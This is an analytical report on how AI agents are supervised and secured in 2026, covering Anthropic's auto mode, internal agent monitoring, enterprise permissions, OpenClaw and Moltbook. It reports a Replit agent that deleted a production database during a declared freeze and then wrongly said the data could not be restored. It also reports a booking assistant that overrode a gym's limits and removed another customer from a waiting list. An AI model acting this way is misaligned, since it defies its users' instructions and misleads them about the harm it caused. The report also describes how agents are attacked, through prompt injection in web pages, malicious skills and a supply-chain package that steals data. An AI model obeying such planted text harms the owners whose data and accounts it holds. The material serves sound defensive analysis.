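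Anthropic's best evidence that auto mode improves on human approval is the study with 1,053 paid testers. While the testers did coding work in a test environment, researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than auto mode alone.

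Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor performance, because even early in a session they refused only about 17% of dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests, they refused about 5%. Another likely reason is that their own work was not at risk, so engineers responsible for a live payment system might do better. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes, and it acknowledged in an earlier engineering account that auto mode is arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully checks every action.

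Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own modes, though, and may have done different kinds of work in each. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs overall.

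The finding of zero successful prompt injections is limited evidence of auto mode's own effect. The same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Claude models without auto mode or any other extra safeguard. If that average covers the same three models, it represents about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing left to stop, and the result is mostly due to the underlying models' resistance to the attacks.

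In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection result. He also describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. In it, a software package from an outsider includes instructions for running its tests, and one of the steps downloads a second package that steals all the data it can reach. Following those instructions is normal programming work, and the command contains nothing obviously malicious. Willison would prefer to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm.

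His argument is strongest when attackers can keep trying. Human reviewers are inattentive in different ways, but auto mode gives very many users much the same classifier, so an attack that gets past it once may work on many of them. None of the published tests used an agent pursuing its own goal, the case most relevant to loss of control. Anthropic reports that it does not currently see such agents and that it tuned the classifier mainly for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes.

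In its February study, Anthropic argued that people need not approve every action if they are in a position to intervene. Auto mode makes it easier for them to leave while the agent works. Sid Chaudhary, head of product at the software company Intempt, welcomed this in InfoQ (2026): "You can now run Claude and actually walk away." Someone who has walked away is unlikely to interrupt a harmful command in time.

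### A deleted production database

In Stix and colleagues' example from July 2025, a coding agent wiped a live database. The agent came from Replit, which offers programming tools in the browser. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was using it to build an application and described the events on X as they happened.

Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. But the agent ran a command that erased the production database, the live one an application depends on, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback feature and it worked.

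Lemkin was supervising only one agent, and he had given it a clear instruction. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent still had write access to the live database, and the harness ran the command without asking him to confirm it. He also had to find out for himself that the agent was wrong about recovery. If he had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still get back.

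Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. It would also add a mode for discussing and planning changes with the agent without making them. Separating the databases is the more reliable fix because it works even if the agent ignores an instruction. Auto mode would probably have blocked the command too, since its classifier receives the user's messages and its default rules cover mass deletion, but that protection would have depended on another model's judgment.

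Anthropic's engineering account describes similar incidents, in which agents deleted shared branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a production database. In a later case, the classifier stopped an agent that was trying to shut down processes across about 2,000 containers (isolated units for running software). The agent had also queued deletions that would have removed hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. The Replit deletion and Anthropic's incidents look like accidents, and people could still stop the agents.

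### Permission systems at other companies

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a similar choice between Auto-review, the closest counterpart to auto mode, and Full Access, which removes most restrictions. In the Trajectory Labs test, prompt injections against Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) under Auto-review and 137 of 720 (19.03%) under Full Access. Auto-review's automated check therefore stopped many attacks on a model that was easier to manipulate.

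The test is weak evidence that Claude Code is safer than Codex today. Anthropic paid for it, and Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model. The test also used its own browser connection, which left out the protections in each company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic announced the results.

A mode's name gives little information about what an agent can do in it. Claude Code's auto mode allows file edits inside a project without checking them, but it is supposed to check a command to delete shared branches. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's agent mode has no permission settings for its browser. Someone who switches between products could easily expect a confirmation request that the new product doesn't make.

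### AI-written code and agents inside AI companies

AI companies are among the heaviest users of coding agents. The Decoder reports, citing Anthropic's figures, that more than 80% of the code entering Anthropic's production software comes from Claude, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Anthropic's leadership puts the share above 90%, counting scripts and experimental code.

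In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. That was before the current generation of coding agents, so the share has probably risen a good deal since.

Both companies report these shares about themselves, and a share of code does not measure how autonomously an agent works. An agent could write the same share whether programmers specify every function and check every line or approve a week's work without reading it. More code also does not mean proportionally more progress. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

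Another Anthropic measure is closer to autonomy. It tracks the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April demonstration in which nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem for over 800 hours in total, or about 89 hours each. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared results. They closed 97% of the performance gap they were working on, while two human researchers had closed 23% in a week.

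Outsiders have begun to check some of Anthropic's claims. In November, METR estimated from internal data and staff interviews that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It credited AI with much of the acceleration. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give. METR's estimate does not confirm what share of code Claude writes or how well people supervise it.

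In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks all their actions before they run. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000 of them, or one in 47,000. If people had spent ten seconds reviewing each decision instead, Anthropic would have needed about 17,000 full-time reviewers.

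A second system examines the agents' work afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. Anthropic's human oversight therefore depends heavily on how well software selects those 50. The block rate would be low if the agents rarely attempted harmful actions, but also if the monitor missed most of their attempts, so the low rate is not evidence that the monitoring works.

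## Agents inside companies and critical infrastructure

Anthropic's staff supervise agents built by their own company, but most other companies build agents on someone else's model and connect them to internal records, where outsiders can observe very little. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026, first released in December 2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues asked the people who build such agents how much the agents do on their own.

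Most of the agents worked within tight limits. In 68% of deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 92.5% of systems served human users rather than other software. Both figures are for 2025 and come from a small, non-random sample.

### Twenty interviews and 86 deployed systems

The researchers interviewed 20 development teams and ran an online survey of people who build agents. Of the 306 survey responses, 86 described an agent in production or in a pilot, and the main results come from those 86. The work ran from April to November 2025. Respondents could skip any question, so the ten-step figure is based on 60 systems and the figure for human users on 67.

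Typical agents followed a sequence of steps that people had set in advance. One helped clinicians obtain approval from insurers by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing medical necessity and identifying risks, always in that order. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used this kind of structure. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it kept the agent in a sandbox, with automated checks before any change reached live systems.

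Teams also limited agents' access to company systems. An agent that investigated outages could read the systems but not change them, so it wrote reports for engineers to act on. The interviewed teams used restrictions such as read-only access mainly to make agents reliable, but also largely relied on them for security. If a company drops these restrictions because models have become reliable enough, it may unintentionally remove a security measure.

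The 92.5% figure is weaker evidence of supervision than it looks. Pan and colleagues say that serving people enables direct human oversight. About 52% of the systems mainly served the company's own employees, who can often check the work, but another 40% served outside customers, who normally receive an answer without seeing how the agent produced it. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work without a user waiting for the result, and some processed requests in overnight batches.

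A limit on the number of steps an agent can take also does not restrict what it can do in each step. An agent needs only one step to send a payment, while it might need 30 to read a long contract.

### What the sample cannot show about late 2026

The researchers started with large technology companies in their professional network and advertised the survey through Berkeley events, an online course and social media. The survey probably misses companies that forbid staff to discuss their systems, as well as employees who connect an agent to their work email without telling the IT department. Those employees' agents are likely to have fewer limits. Even if the 60 systems had been a random sample, the true share with a ten-step limit could plausibly have been anywhere from 56% to 79%. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

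The survey's age is the larger problem. Teams named models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced. Teams had kept runs short partly because agents made more mistakes on complex tasks, so better models give them a reason to allow longer runs. Coding tools have already moved in that direction by making auto-approve easier to use. But Pan and colleagues think many companies may deliberately keep human review. The 68% figure is probably too high for late 2026, but only repeating the survey could show by how much.

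### Adoption in 2026

More recent data show that agents have spread in large organisations. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey for the consulting company McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

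According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the survey ran online in May and June and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, weighted by each country's share of world GDP. The 40% result is a share of respondents, several of whom may work for the same firm, though news reports often present it as a share of large firms. Of the respondents who used AI in their own jobs, about 72% were executives or senior managers, who may not know what access their company's agents have. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI.

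The 40% counts every organisation scaling agents in at least one part of the business. The shares for individual functions are much lower. Across organisations of all sizes, 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. The manufacturing figure is low partly because many of the organisations have no factories. These answers show that more companies are adopting agents, but not how many agents each company runs.

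Stein's counts of MCP tools are the best public data on the kind of access agents have. They show that tools that act on the outside world rose to 65% of estimated use. Stein also found that, among servers published by registered companies such as PayPal and Microsoft, the share of downloads going to tools that act rose from 21% to 71%, so the shift is not limited to hobbyists. Most of these tools support work of medium consequence, such as administering computer systems. The main exception is finance, where the number of servers with tools that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

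These shares may be inaccurate because Stein has download figures for servers but not for individual tools, so each download counts as one use of every tool on the server. If a company downloads a server with one tool for reading files and nine for changing them, that counts as nine uses of tools that act, even if the agent only reads files. Stein also cannot observe the private tools that companies build for their own systems.

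### What developers disclose about safety

A company that buys an agent depends on what the seller discloses. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. Thirteen were platforms for automating business tasks, and the rest were chat applications and browsers.

For each of the 30 agents, the researchers looked for eight kinds of information about safety, evaluation and social impact. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Business platforms had the highest share of missing entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat applications. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Developers of only four agents had published safety documentation for the agent itself and not just for the underlying model. This matters because a model that behaves well in a chat window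 may behave differently once it has tools and a memory.

A developer with an empty entry may still have done testing, and some may share results with customers under confidentiality agreements. But the researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four companies sent substantive comments.

The index also helps explain how a business agent can officially be under close supervision but receive little in practice. People usually design the agent's workflow step by step, but an event such as a new email then starts it, often with nobody involved. On HubSpot's platform, actions require approval by default, but customers can let automatically triggered agents run without it. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop an agent in four products, including HubSpot's and IBM's, although all four could run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options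 were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

A company with no direct way to shut down an agent can still cut off the agent's access by cancelling its credentials, but only if the company knows which credentials the agent has.

### How permissions accumulate

Companies usually give an agent its own service account, an account that belongs to software instead of a person. The agent can then work at night or while its owner is on holiday. It also keeps its access when staff change jobs, unless someone remembers to review it.

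Consider an invented water company that wants an agent to answer suppliers' questions about unpaid invoices. The agent only needs to read payment records. Over six months, several employees make decisions that each save some work:

| Month | Decision | Effect on the invoice agent's access |
|---|---|---|
| January | IT creates a service account for the agent | The agent can log in to the finance system at any hour |
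| January | An administrator copies the permissions of Dana, an accounts clerk, to avoid choosing them one by one | The agent can do whatever Dana can, including changing suppliers' bank details |
| February | A developer creates a token that never expires, so that the agent won't suddenly stop working | Anyone who obtains the token has the same access until someone cancels it |
| April | The maintenance team lets its parts-ordering agent send requests to the invoice agent | Forty engineers can now use the invoice agent indirectly |
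| June | Dana moves to another department and loses her finance permissions | The agent keeps its copy of them |

In September, a fraudster posing as a pump supplier emails the maintenance team, saying that the supplier has changed banks and asking the team to update its details before the next order. The parts-ordering agent reads the email and passes the request to the invoice agent. The invoice agent trusts requests from the parts-ordering agent and has permission to change the bank details, so it updates them. The company's next payment goes to the fraudster. The log shows only that the invoice agent updated a supplier's record, which looks like routine work.

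Nobody at the company decided to let a stranger change bank details by email. The parts-ordering agent could not make the change, and the invoice agent would never have received the email. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that is tricked into misusing its authority. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber agencies from five countries, gives a similar example. In it, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's excessive permissions to alter contracts and approve payments.

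Read-only access would have prevented the fraud at the water company, since answering questions about invoices never requires changing bank details. The company could also have required an employee to phone the supplier before any such change. An expiry date on the token would not have prevented the loss, because the agent was using the token as the company intended. Expiry protects against a different attack, in which someone finds an old copy of the token in a configuration file.

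Another solution is to give the agent only the permissions of whoever makes each request. One team in Pan and colleagues' study used access controls that mirrored those of its users. At the water company, the invoice agent would have refused a request that came through the maintenance team, because engineers cannot edit bank details themselves. By contrast, copying Dana's permissions to the agent once extends her access to everyone who can reach it.

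The water company can at least shut down both agents, because it owns them. It would have less control over another company's agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a platform with agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. If a supplier's agent sent the emails, the water company could block it but could not inspect its instructions or switch it off. Each company might fully control its own agent and still be unable to stop a harmful exchange until the other company acted.

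### What the five countries said about critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society depends on, such as electricity, water, hospitals and transport. Agents that control these systems would be much more concerning than agents that handle invoices, so it is important to know whether companies have deployed them there.

The five-country guidance, published on May 1, 2026, comes from the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA (2026) and the National Security Agency in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its introduction says that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical capabilities. The guidance gives no number of agents or operators and describes no deployments. CISA's announcement is similarly general and refers to "mission-critical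 environments".

The guidance warns that organisations can grant agents too much access and that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. It presents these as risks to manage, not as findings about power stations or water plants. Some accounts went well beyond this, such as Doolpa's *CISA, NSA and Five Eyes Allies Release First Joint Agentic AI Security* (2026), which claimed the document warns that agents are "already inside critical infrastructure with far more privilege than organizations can safely monitor".

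The wording also covers very different kinds of use. An agent that drafts customer replies for an electricity company operates in a critical infrastructure sector, even if it has no connection to the equipment that controls the grid. The agencies' statement deserves some weight because they may know about deployments they cannot publish. It supports the claim that organisations in these sectors use agents, but not that agents run the infrastructure.

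Other data do not show how widely agents are used in critical infrastructure. McKinsey groups energy companies with materials companies, so its figures combine grid operators and mining companies. Stein found relatively few company-published servers for high-stakes work outside finance, though he did find tools for managing medication and steering drones. He notes that private deployments may include more such tools.

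The agencies' advice is stricter than much current practice. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. But 69% of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey retrieved confidential data in 2025. A company that followed the guidance literally would have to withdraw many agents it considers successful.

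Much of the detailed advice applies to the water company. The agencies recommend that each agent have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, with credentials that expire when the job is done. They want organisations to keep a register of authorised agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent not on it. The register would also help a company regain control after an incident, because it would show which credentials to cancel.

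The agencies also say that the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. In one of their examples, a company gives an agent broad access to all its devices so that it can install security updates. An employee outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and the company loses records that could have revealed an attack. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review every request to delete them.

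This example and the procurement case are hypothetical. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) connected the guidance to an incident, reported by ABC News, in which a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved either action, and the assistant could not undo the removal. The harm was small, but the case shows that an agent can affect someone who never agreed to deal with it.

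### Why surveys of agent incidents are weak evidence

Security companies also survey businesses about incidents involving AI agents, and the share reporting an incident often makes headlines. These surveys are weak evidence of how often agents cause harm, even when respondents answer honestly.

The share of companies that report an incident depends heavily on how many agents each company runs. Suppose every agent has a one in a thousand chance per year of making a mistake that its owner would report. About 1% of companies with ten agents would report an incident in a year, compared with about 63% of companies with a thousand equally reliable agents. As companies add agents, this share will rise even if each agent becomes somewhat safer.

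Survey results also depend on what companies notice. A business with good logs may report an incident because an agent emailed the wrong customer, while a business that lost far more data through an agent may report none because nobody looked. Surveys can also group very different events under one label, from a suspected misconfiguration to a confirmed theft. A security company that runs a survey has a commercial interest in a high number, which can influence how it words the questions and whom it asks.

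Independent researchers face some of the same problems. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of their 30 agents. That count includes weaknesses that researchers demonstrated before anyone was harmed, and popular products attract more researchers. The count is evidence that security problems affect major products, but it is not an incident rate. Estimating a rate would require a company to publish how many agents it ran, how many actions they took and how it searched for failures. Anthropic has published some of this information for its own agents, but few other companies have published anything comparable.

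## OpenClaw and Moltbook: agents that people run on their own machines

OpenClaw is a free program that lets people run a personal AI agent on their own machines, so no company can publish figures on these agents the way Anthropic can for the agents it operates. OpenClaw spread quickly in early 2026, and internet scans soon found copies that strangers could reach, with counts ranging from about 21,600 to more than 135,000.

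Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot and later briefly renamed it Moltbot. The program is open source, so anyone can copy and change its code. In February, OpenAI hired Steinberger, and he began moving the project to a separate foundation, according to Hindustan Times' *This Viral AI Project Went From Side Hustle to Coveted Prize*.

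### Where OpenClaw runs and what it can reach

Most devices can run OpenClaw, even an old Android phone. Apple's Mac mini, a small desktop computer, was the favourite, and Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis* reports that the versions with the most memory sold out. The language model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Owners can run a model on their own hardware, but this is expensive.

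A background program called the Gateway connects OpenClaw's parts. It holds the agent's settings, credentials and connections to messaging apps, according to *The trust boundary*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation. Owners message their agent through WhatsApp, Telegram or iMessage. An owner on a train could ask for a contract, and the agent could find the file on their home computer and email it.

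The agent can run any shell command, read and write files, use network services and send messages, according to the January edition of OpenClaw's *Security* (2026). The agent may therefore be able to reach every file and logged-in account on the machine. The same page warned that no setup is "perfectly secure". OpenClaw can run an agent's commands in a sandbox, but does not do so by default.

By default, most messaging channels reply to an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not pass the message to the agent. OpenClaw's security guidance assumes that each Gateway has one trusted operator. A Gateway is not designed to protect its users from each other, so people who don't fully trust each other should not share one.

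### Checks every half hour

OpenClaw can also start work without a message from its owner. Setup creates a scheduled job called "Proactive check", which normally runs the agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. If nothing does, the agent finishes silently. The owner can change the schedule or delete the job.

An agent on this schedule runs 48 times a day, including 16 times during its owner's eight hours of sleep. If its checks include email, a malicious message that arrives at 2 a.m. could influence it by 2:30. The agent can also edit the notes that a scheduled job reads on its next run, so a mistake or a planted instruction could carry over.

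Earlier versions used a separate "heartbeat" feature for these checks. When the project converted heartbeats to ordinary scheduled jobs, it removed a rule that skipped a check if there was no way to deliver the result. A converted check can now run even if its owner will never receive the result.

### Malicious skills

People extend OpenClaw with skills, which are packages of written instructions for tasks such as using a particular online service. The agent reads the instructions when it needs them. Most users get skills from ClawHub, the project's public marketplace.

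A malicious skill can target the owner as well as the agent. Many skills include setup steps, such as pasting a command into the computer's terminal or downloading and running a program. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, warned that users have learned to trust such steps, which makes the steps useful to attackers. The security company Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious, according to Xataka. This figure does not measure how many people installed them.

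In February, the project announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. It also added a scanner called ClawScan. In a study running from February to May, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked. After Unit 42 reported them, the project deleted the skills and banned the accounts involved.

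Two teams reached the counts of 341 and five by searching in different ways, and Unit 42 was looking for skills that had got past the scanners, so the fall does not measure how much safer ClawHub became. Some harmful skills are hard for any scanner to recognise. For example, a skill for handling invoices might tell the agent to send a copy of each invoice to an "archive" address that belongs to a thief. The skill would contain no malware, and a legitimate skill could include a nearly identical instruction.

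### How many copies were exposed

The Gateway has a control page that the owner opens in a browser. By default, only the computer that runs OpenClaw can reach it, but some owners expose it to the internet. If the page does not require a password or other authentication, anyone who finds it may be able to give the agent orders and use its credentials.

Censys, a company that scans the internet, published an early count of exposed OpenClaw instances in *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026). SecurityScorecard, a security company, saw its own count rise, and news reports give totals of more than 40,000 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*) and more than 135,000 (*More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*). Longform.social, a little-known site, reports a later Censys figure.

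| Scanner | Date in 2026 | Exposed copies | How it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | January 31 | 21,639 | Web pages with the title of the control page |
| SecurityScorecard | February | 40,214, at 28,663 internet addresses | Its own continuous scans |
| SecurityScorecard | February | More than 135,000 | Its own continuous scans |
| Censys | March 31 | 63,070 | Characteristic responses from the software |

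The counts differ partly because OpenClaw was spreading while the companies scanned, and partly because the companies used different methods. In January, Censys searched for page titles containing the program's two earlier names, so it would have missed any copy whose control page already had the name OpenClaw. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, finds far fewer copies because it counts only those whose first response identifies the program.

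The unit matters too. SecurityScorecard's lower total would fall by 29% if it counted internet addresses, because some addresses host several copies.

SecurityScorecard's higher figure for February is more than twice the Censys figure for the end of March, so growth cannot explain the difference. Many owners may have closed off their copies in between, or SecurityScorecard may have added up every copy it saw over several weeks while Censys counted those online at one time. A VentureBeat report, summarised by Claw Times, gives a total of 500,000, but that is nearly four times the highest count from these scans and needs much better support.

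Scans that look for a page's title do not test whether the page requires a password, so a stranger may not be able to control an exposed copy. SecurityScorecard classed 63% of the copies it found as vulnerable and linked 549 to earlier breaches, though this does not show that OpenClaw caused those breaches. The scans also miss copies that use the default setting, so they cannot be used to estimate how many people use OpenClaw.

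Outsiders look for exposed copies of OpenClaw. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, ran a decoy system that recorded 52 requests related to OpenClaw and other AI tools between March 10 and April 13. Criminals have since run a campaign to hijack exposed AI systems.

Such access is valuable to criminals. Claw Times reported that one offered to sell access to a chief executive's computer, including his company's production database, keys to a trading account and every conversation with his OpenClaw agent. The agent had stored its records in unencrypted text files.

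A password on the control page does not prevent prompt injection, because the agent fetches the malicious text itself. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes an agent that researches a topic online and writes a social media post about it. A web page could contain hidden instructions telling the agent to read the owner's passwords and include them in the post. The owner asked for the research and the post, so neither step would look unusual.

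### What the project changed and who uses it now

The project now offers a command that checks an installation for unsafe settings. By September, according to the project's documentation, the Gateway accepted outside connections only if the owner had set up authentication. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that OpenClaw 2.0, released around the start of that month, changed the installation process, skills, scheduled jobs and security.

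The current version of OpenClaw's *Security* describes the default settings as conservative and users who keep them as "in good shape". This is too reassuring, because OpenClaw leaves its sandbox off by default. The defaults limit who can contact the agent, but they do much less to limit the damage if the agent follows a malicious instruction in a web page or makes a serious mistake.

Osawa and Drew report in *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* that volunteers still managed OpenClaw in June. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, had earlier advised non-experts to avoid the tool, according to Sharma's *How OpenClaw Went Viral, and What It Means for AI Agents*. At a conference this autumn, he recommended having a second agent grant or refuse permissions, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*. Claude Code's auto mode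 works similarly and still misses some dangerous actions.

Interest in OpenClaw remains high, but the number of active users is unknown. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) bases its headline on 4.7 million downloads in one week, but as with the MCP software kits, downloads cannot be converted into a number of users. Steinberger's own figures, quoted by The AI Corner, are better evidence of a large community. In eight months, more than 18,000 people reported a problem or proposed a change to the code, and almost 3,000 contributed code. Most users never do either, so OpenClaw probably has far more users than this.

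Xiaomi and LG have built their own agents on OpenClaw's code, so it also reaches people who may never install OpenClaw themselves. Google, Meta and OpenAI have launched competing personal agents.

### Counting the agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, modelled on Reddit. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on January 28, 2026, mainly for OpenClaw agents. An owner tells an agent to read a file of instructions, and the agent then registers and posts through a programming interface. Moltbook recommends that agents return every 30 minutes to read, comment and vote, so an agent can stay active without new requests from its owner.

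Within days, Moltbook reported more than 1.4 million agents. But security researcher Gal Nagli said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single OpenClaw agent, according to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*. If so, one person registered more than a third of the reported agents.

A security failure also indicated how few people were involved. Four days after the launch, journalists reported that Moltbook had left its database open to the public. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, the database contained 1.5 million agent keys but only a little over 35,000 email addresses, or about 43 agents per address. This ratio is only a rough guide to ownership, since some addresses may have belonged to people with no agent and some owners may have left no address.

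On October 1, Moltbook reported 2.92 million registered agents. Only 214,000, or 7.3%, had a verified link to a person, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). To create the link, the owner must confirm an email address and post a code on X. The number of verified owners could be well below 214,000, because one person can own several agents. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link as optional, so the other 2.7 million accounts are not necessarily fake.

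The number of registered accounts is also a poor measure of activity. Exame collected 24,538 posts, sampled at four fixed times a day, and found that ten accounts had written 52% of the posts from June to September. In the site's first, viral phase, the ten most active accounts had written 6%. One account averaged 410 posts a day, or one every three and a half minutes, although Moltbook's public limit is one every 30 minutes.

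### Human direction and influence between agents

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents seemed to discuss consciousness, invent a religion and plan to talk where people could not watch. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, and later called the site "a dumpster fire". He had highlighted a widely shared post in which an agent appeared to want private spaces for bots, but MIT Technology Review found that a person had written it, according to Sharma's *Moltbook hype fades as bot-only social network turns out be 'AI theatre'*.

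People could shape what appeared on Moltbook by telling their agents what to post, or by setting up a program to pass the test that was supposed to admit only machines. While the database was open, anyone could also take an agent's key and post under its name. Some people had money at stake. In *Welcome to Moltbook*, thezvi noted at the time that several of the top posts in the first days promoted cryptocurrencies.

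In *The Moltbook Illusion*, a paper that has not been peer reviewed, Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to measure human influence more systematically. Li used patterns of activity and other signs to estimate which agents were acting autonomously. According to Exame, none of the viral phenomena began with an agent that Li classed as clearly autonomous. The method is limited because regular posting shows that a program is running on a schedule, but not who chose the subject of its posts.

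Some research on Moltbook, such as *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), makes the doubtful assumption that the network has no human users in the interaction loop. If people wrote or directed many of the posts, patterns in them may reflect human choices rather than how agents behave together.

The evidence that agents influenced one another is weak. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that their interaction may be a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online, with little sustained exchange, but it does not rule out that agents have a very different kind of social behaviour.

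*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites two earlier findings, neither of which shows that posts influenced agents' actions. The top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, but one person with thousands of accounts could produce many of those votes. A study by Manik found language encouraging some action in 18.4% of posts, which matters for security because any agent that reads such a post could treat it as an instruction. To show influence, researchers would need to find agents that did what the posts urged and would not otherwise have done it.

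Meta bought Moltbook in March, and Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined its AI research division. The site is still running, but its posts now cover more ordinary subjects. Between the viral phase and the summer, the share of posts with terms related to consciousness and existence fell from 5.4% to 1.1% in Exame's sample, while the share about building agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. Most of that change came after June, so the sale may have had little effect on it.

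### Who can switch these agents off

An OpenClaw owner can normally stop an agent by closing the program or turning off the computer. No single company can stop all of them, because the copies run on machines that belong to many different people. Several organisations can each stop some of them:

| Who acts | What they can stop | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The OpenClaw project | New downloads from its own site and skills on ClawHub | Copies already installed |
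| A model provider | Agents that use its models through accounts it can identify | Agents that can use another model |
| A hosting company | Agents on its servers | Agents on home computers |
| A messaging company | Conversations through its app | Scheduled jobs |

Model providers have the most power over these agents, because many owners get their model from a few large companies. Anthropic has already barred customers from running OpenClaw through their Claude subscriptions, according to Xataka. That decision affected machines all over the world that Anthropic did not own.

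The ban was also limited because owners could pay for a model in another way or choose a different one. OpenClaw lets an owner approve several models for one agent, so switching may take only a change of settings. A cutoff would stop an agent completely only if every provider the agent could use distinguished its requests from those of other customers and refused them. No provider could cut off an agent whose model runs on its owner's computer.

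If an owner loses interest but leaves the computer on, the agent's half-hourly checks can continue with nobody reading the results. If the agent uses a commercial model, the checks stop when the account runs out of money or the provider closes it, but with a local model they can go on until someone turns off the machine.

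## Personal agents in customers' bank accounts

In October 2026, several large US banks said they were blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts. Most of these agents had got in using passwords that customers gave them. Anonymous sources described agents that seemed to go beyond their instructions, but no public report has confirmed that a customer lost money.

Many OpenClaw owners run their agents themselves, but banks also worry about agents that large companies offer as finished products. The banks' main example is Muse, Meta's personal agent.

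### How Muse gets into an account

Muse is built to run errands online for its user, such as shopping or booking a flight. According to Mother Jones, it can also analyse the user's spending and help them plan ahead. It can get access to a bank account in two ways.

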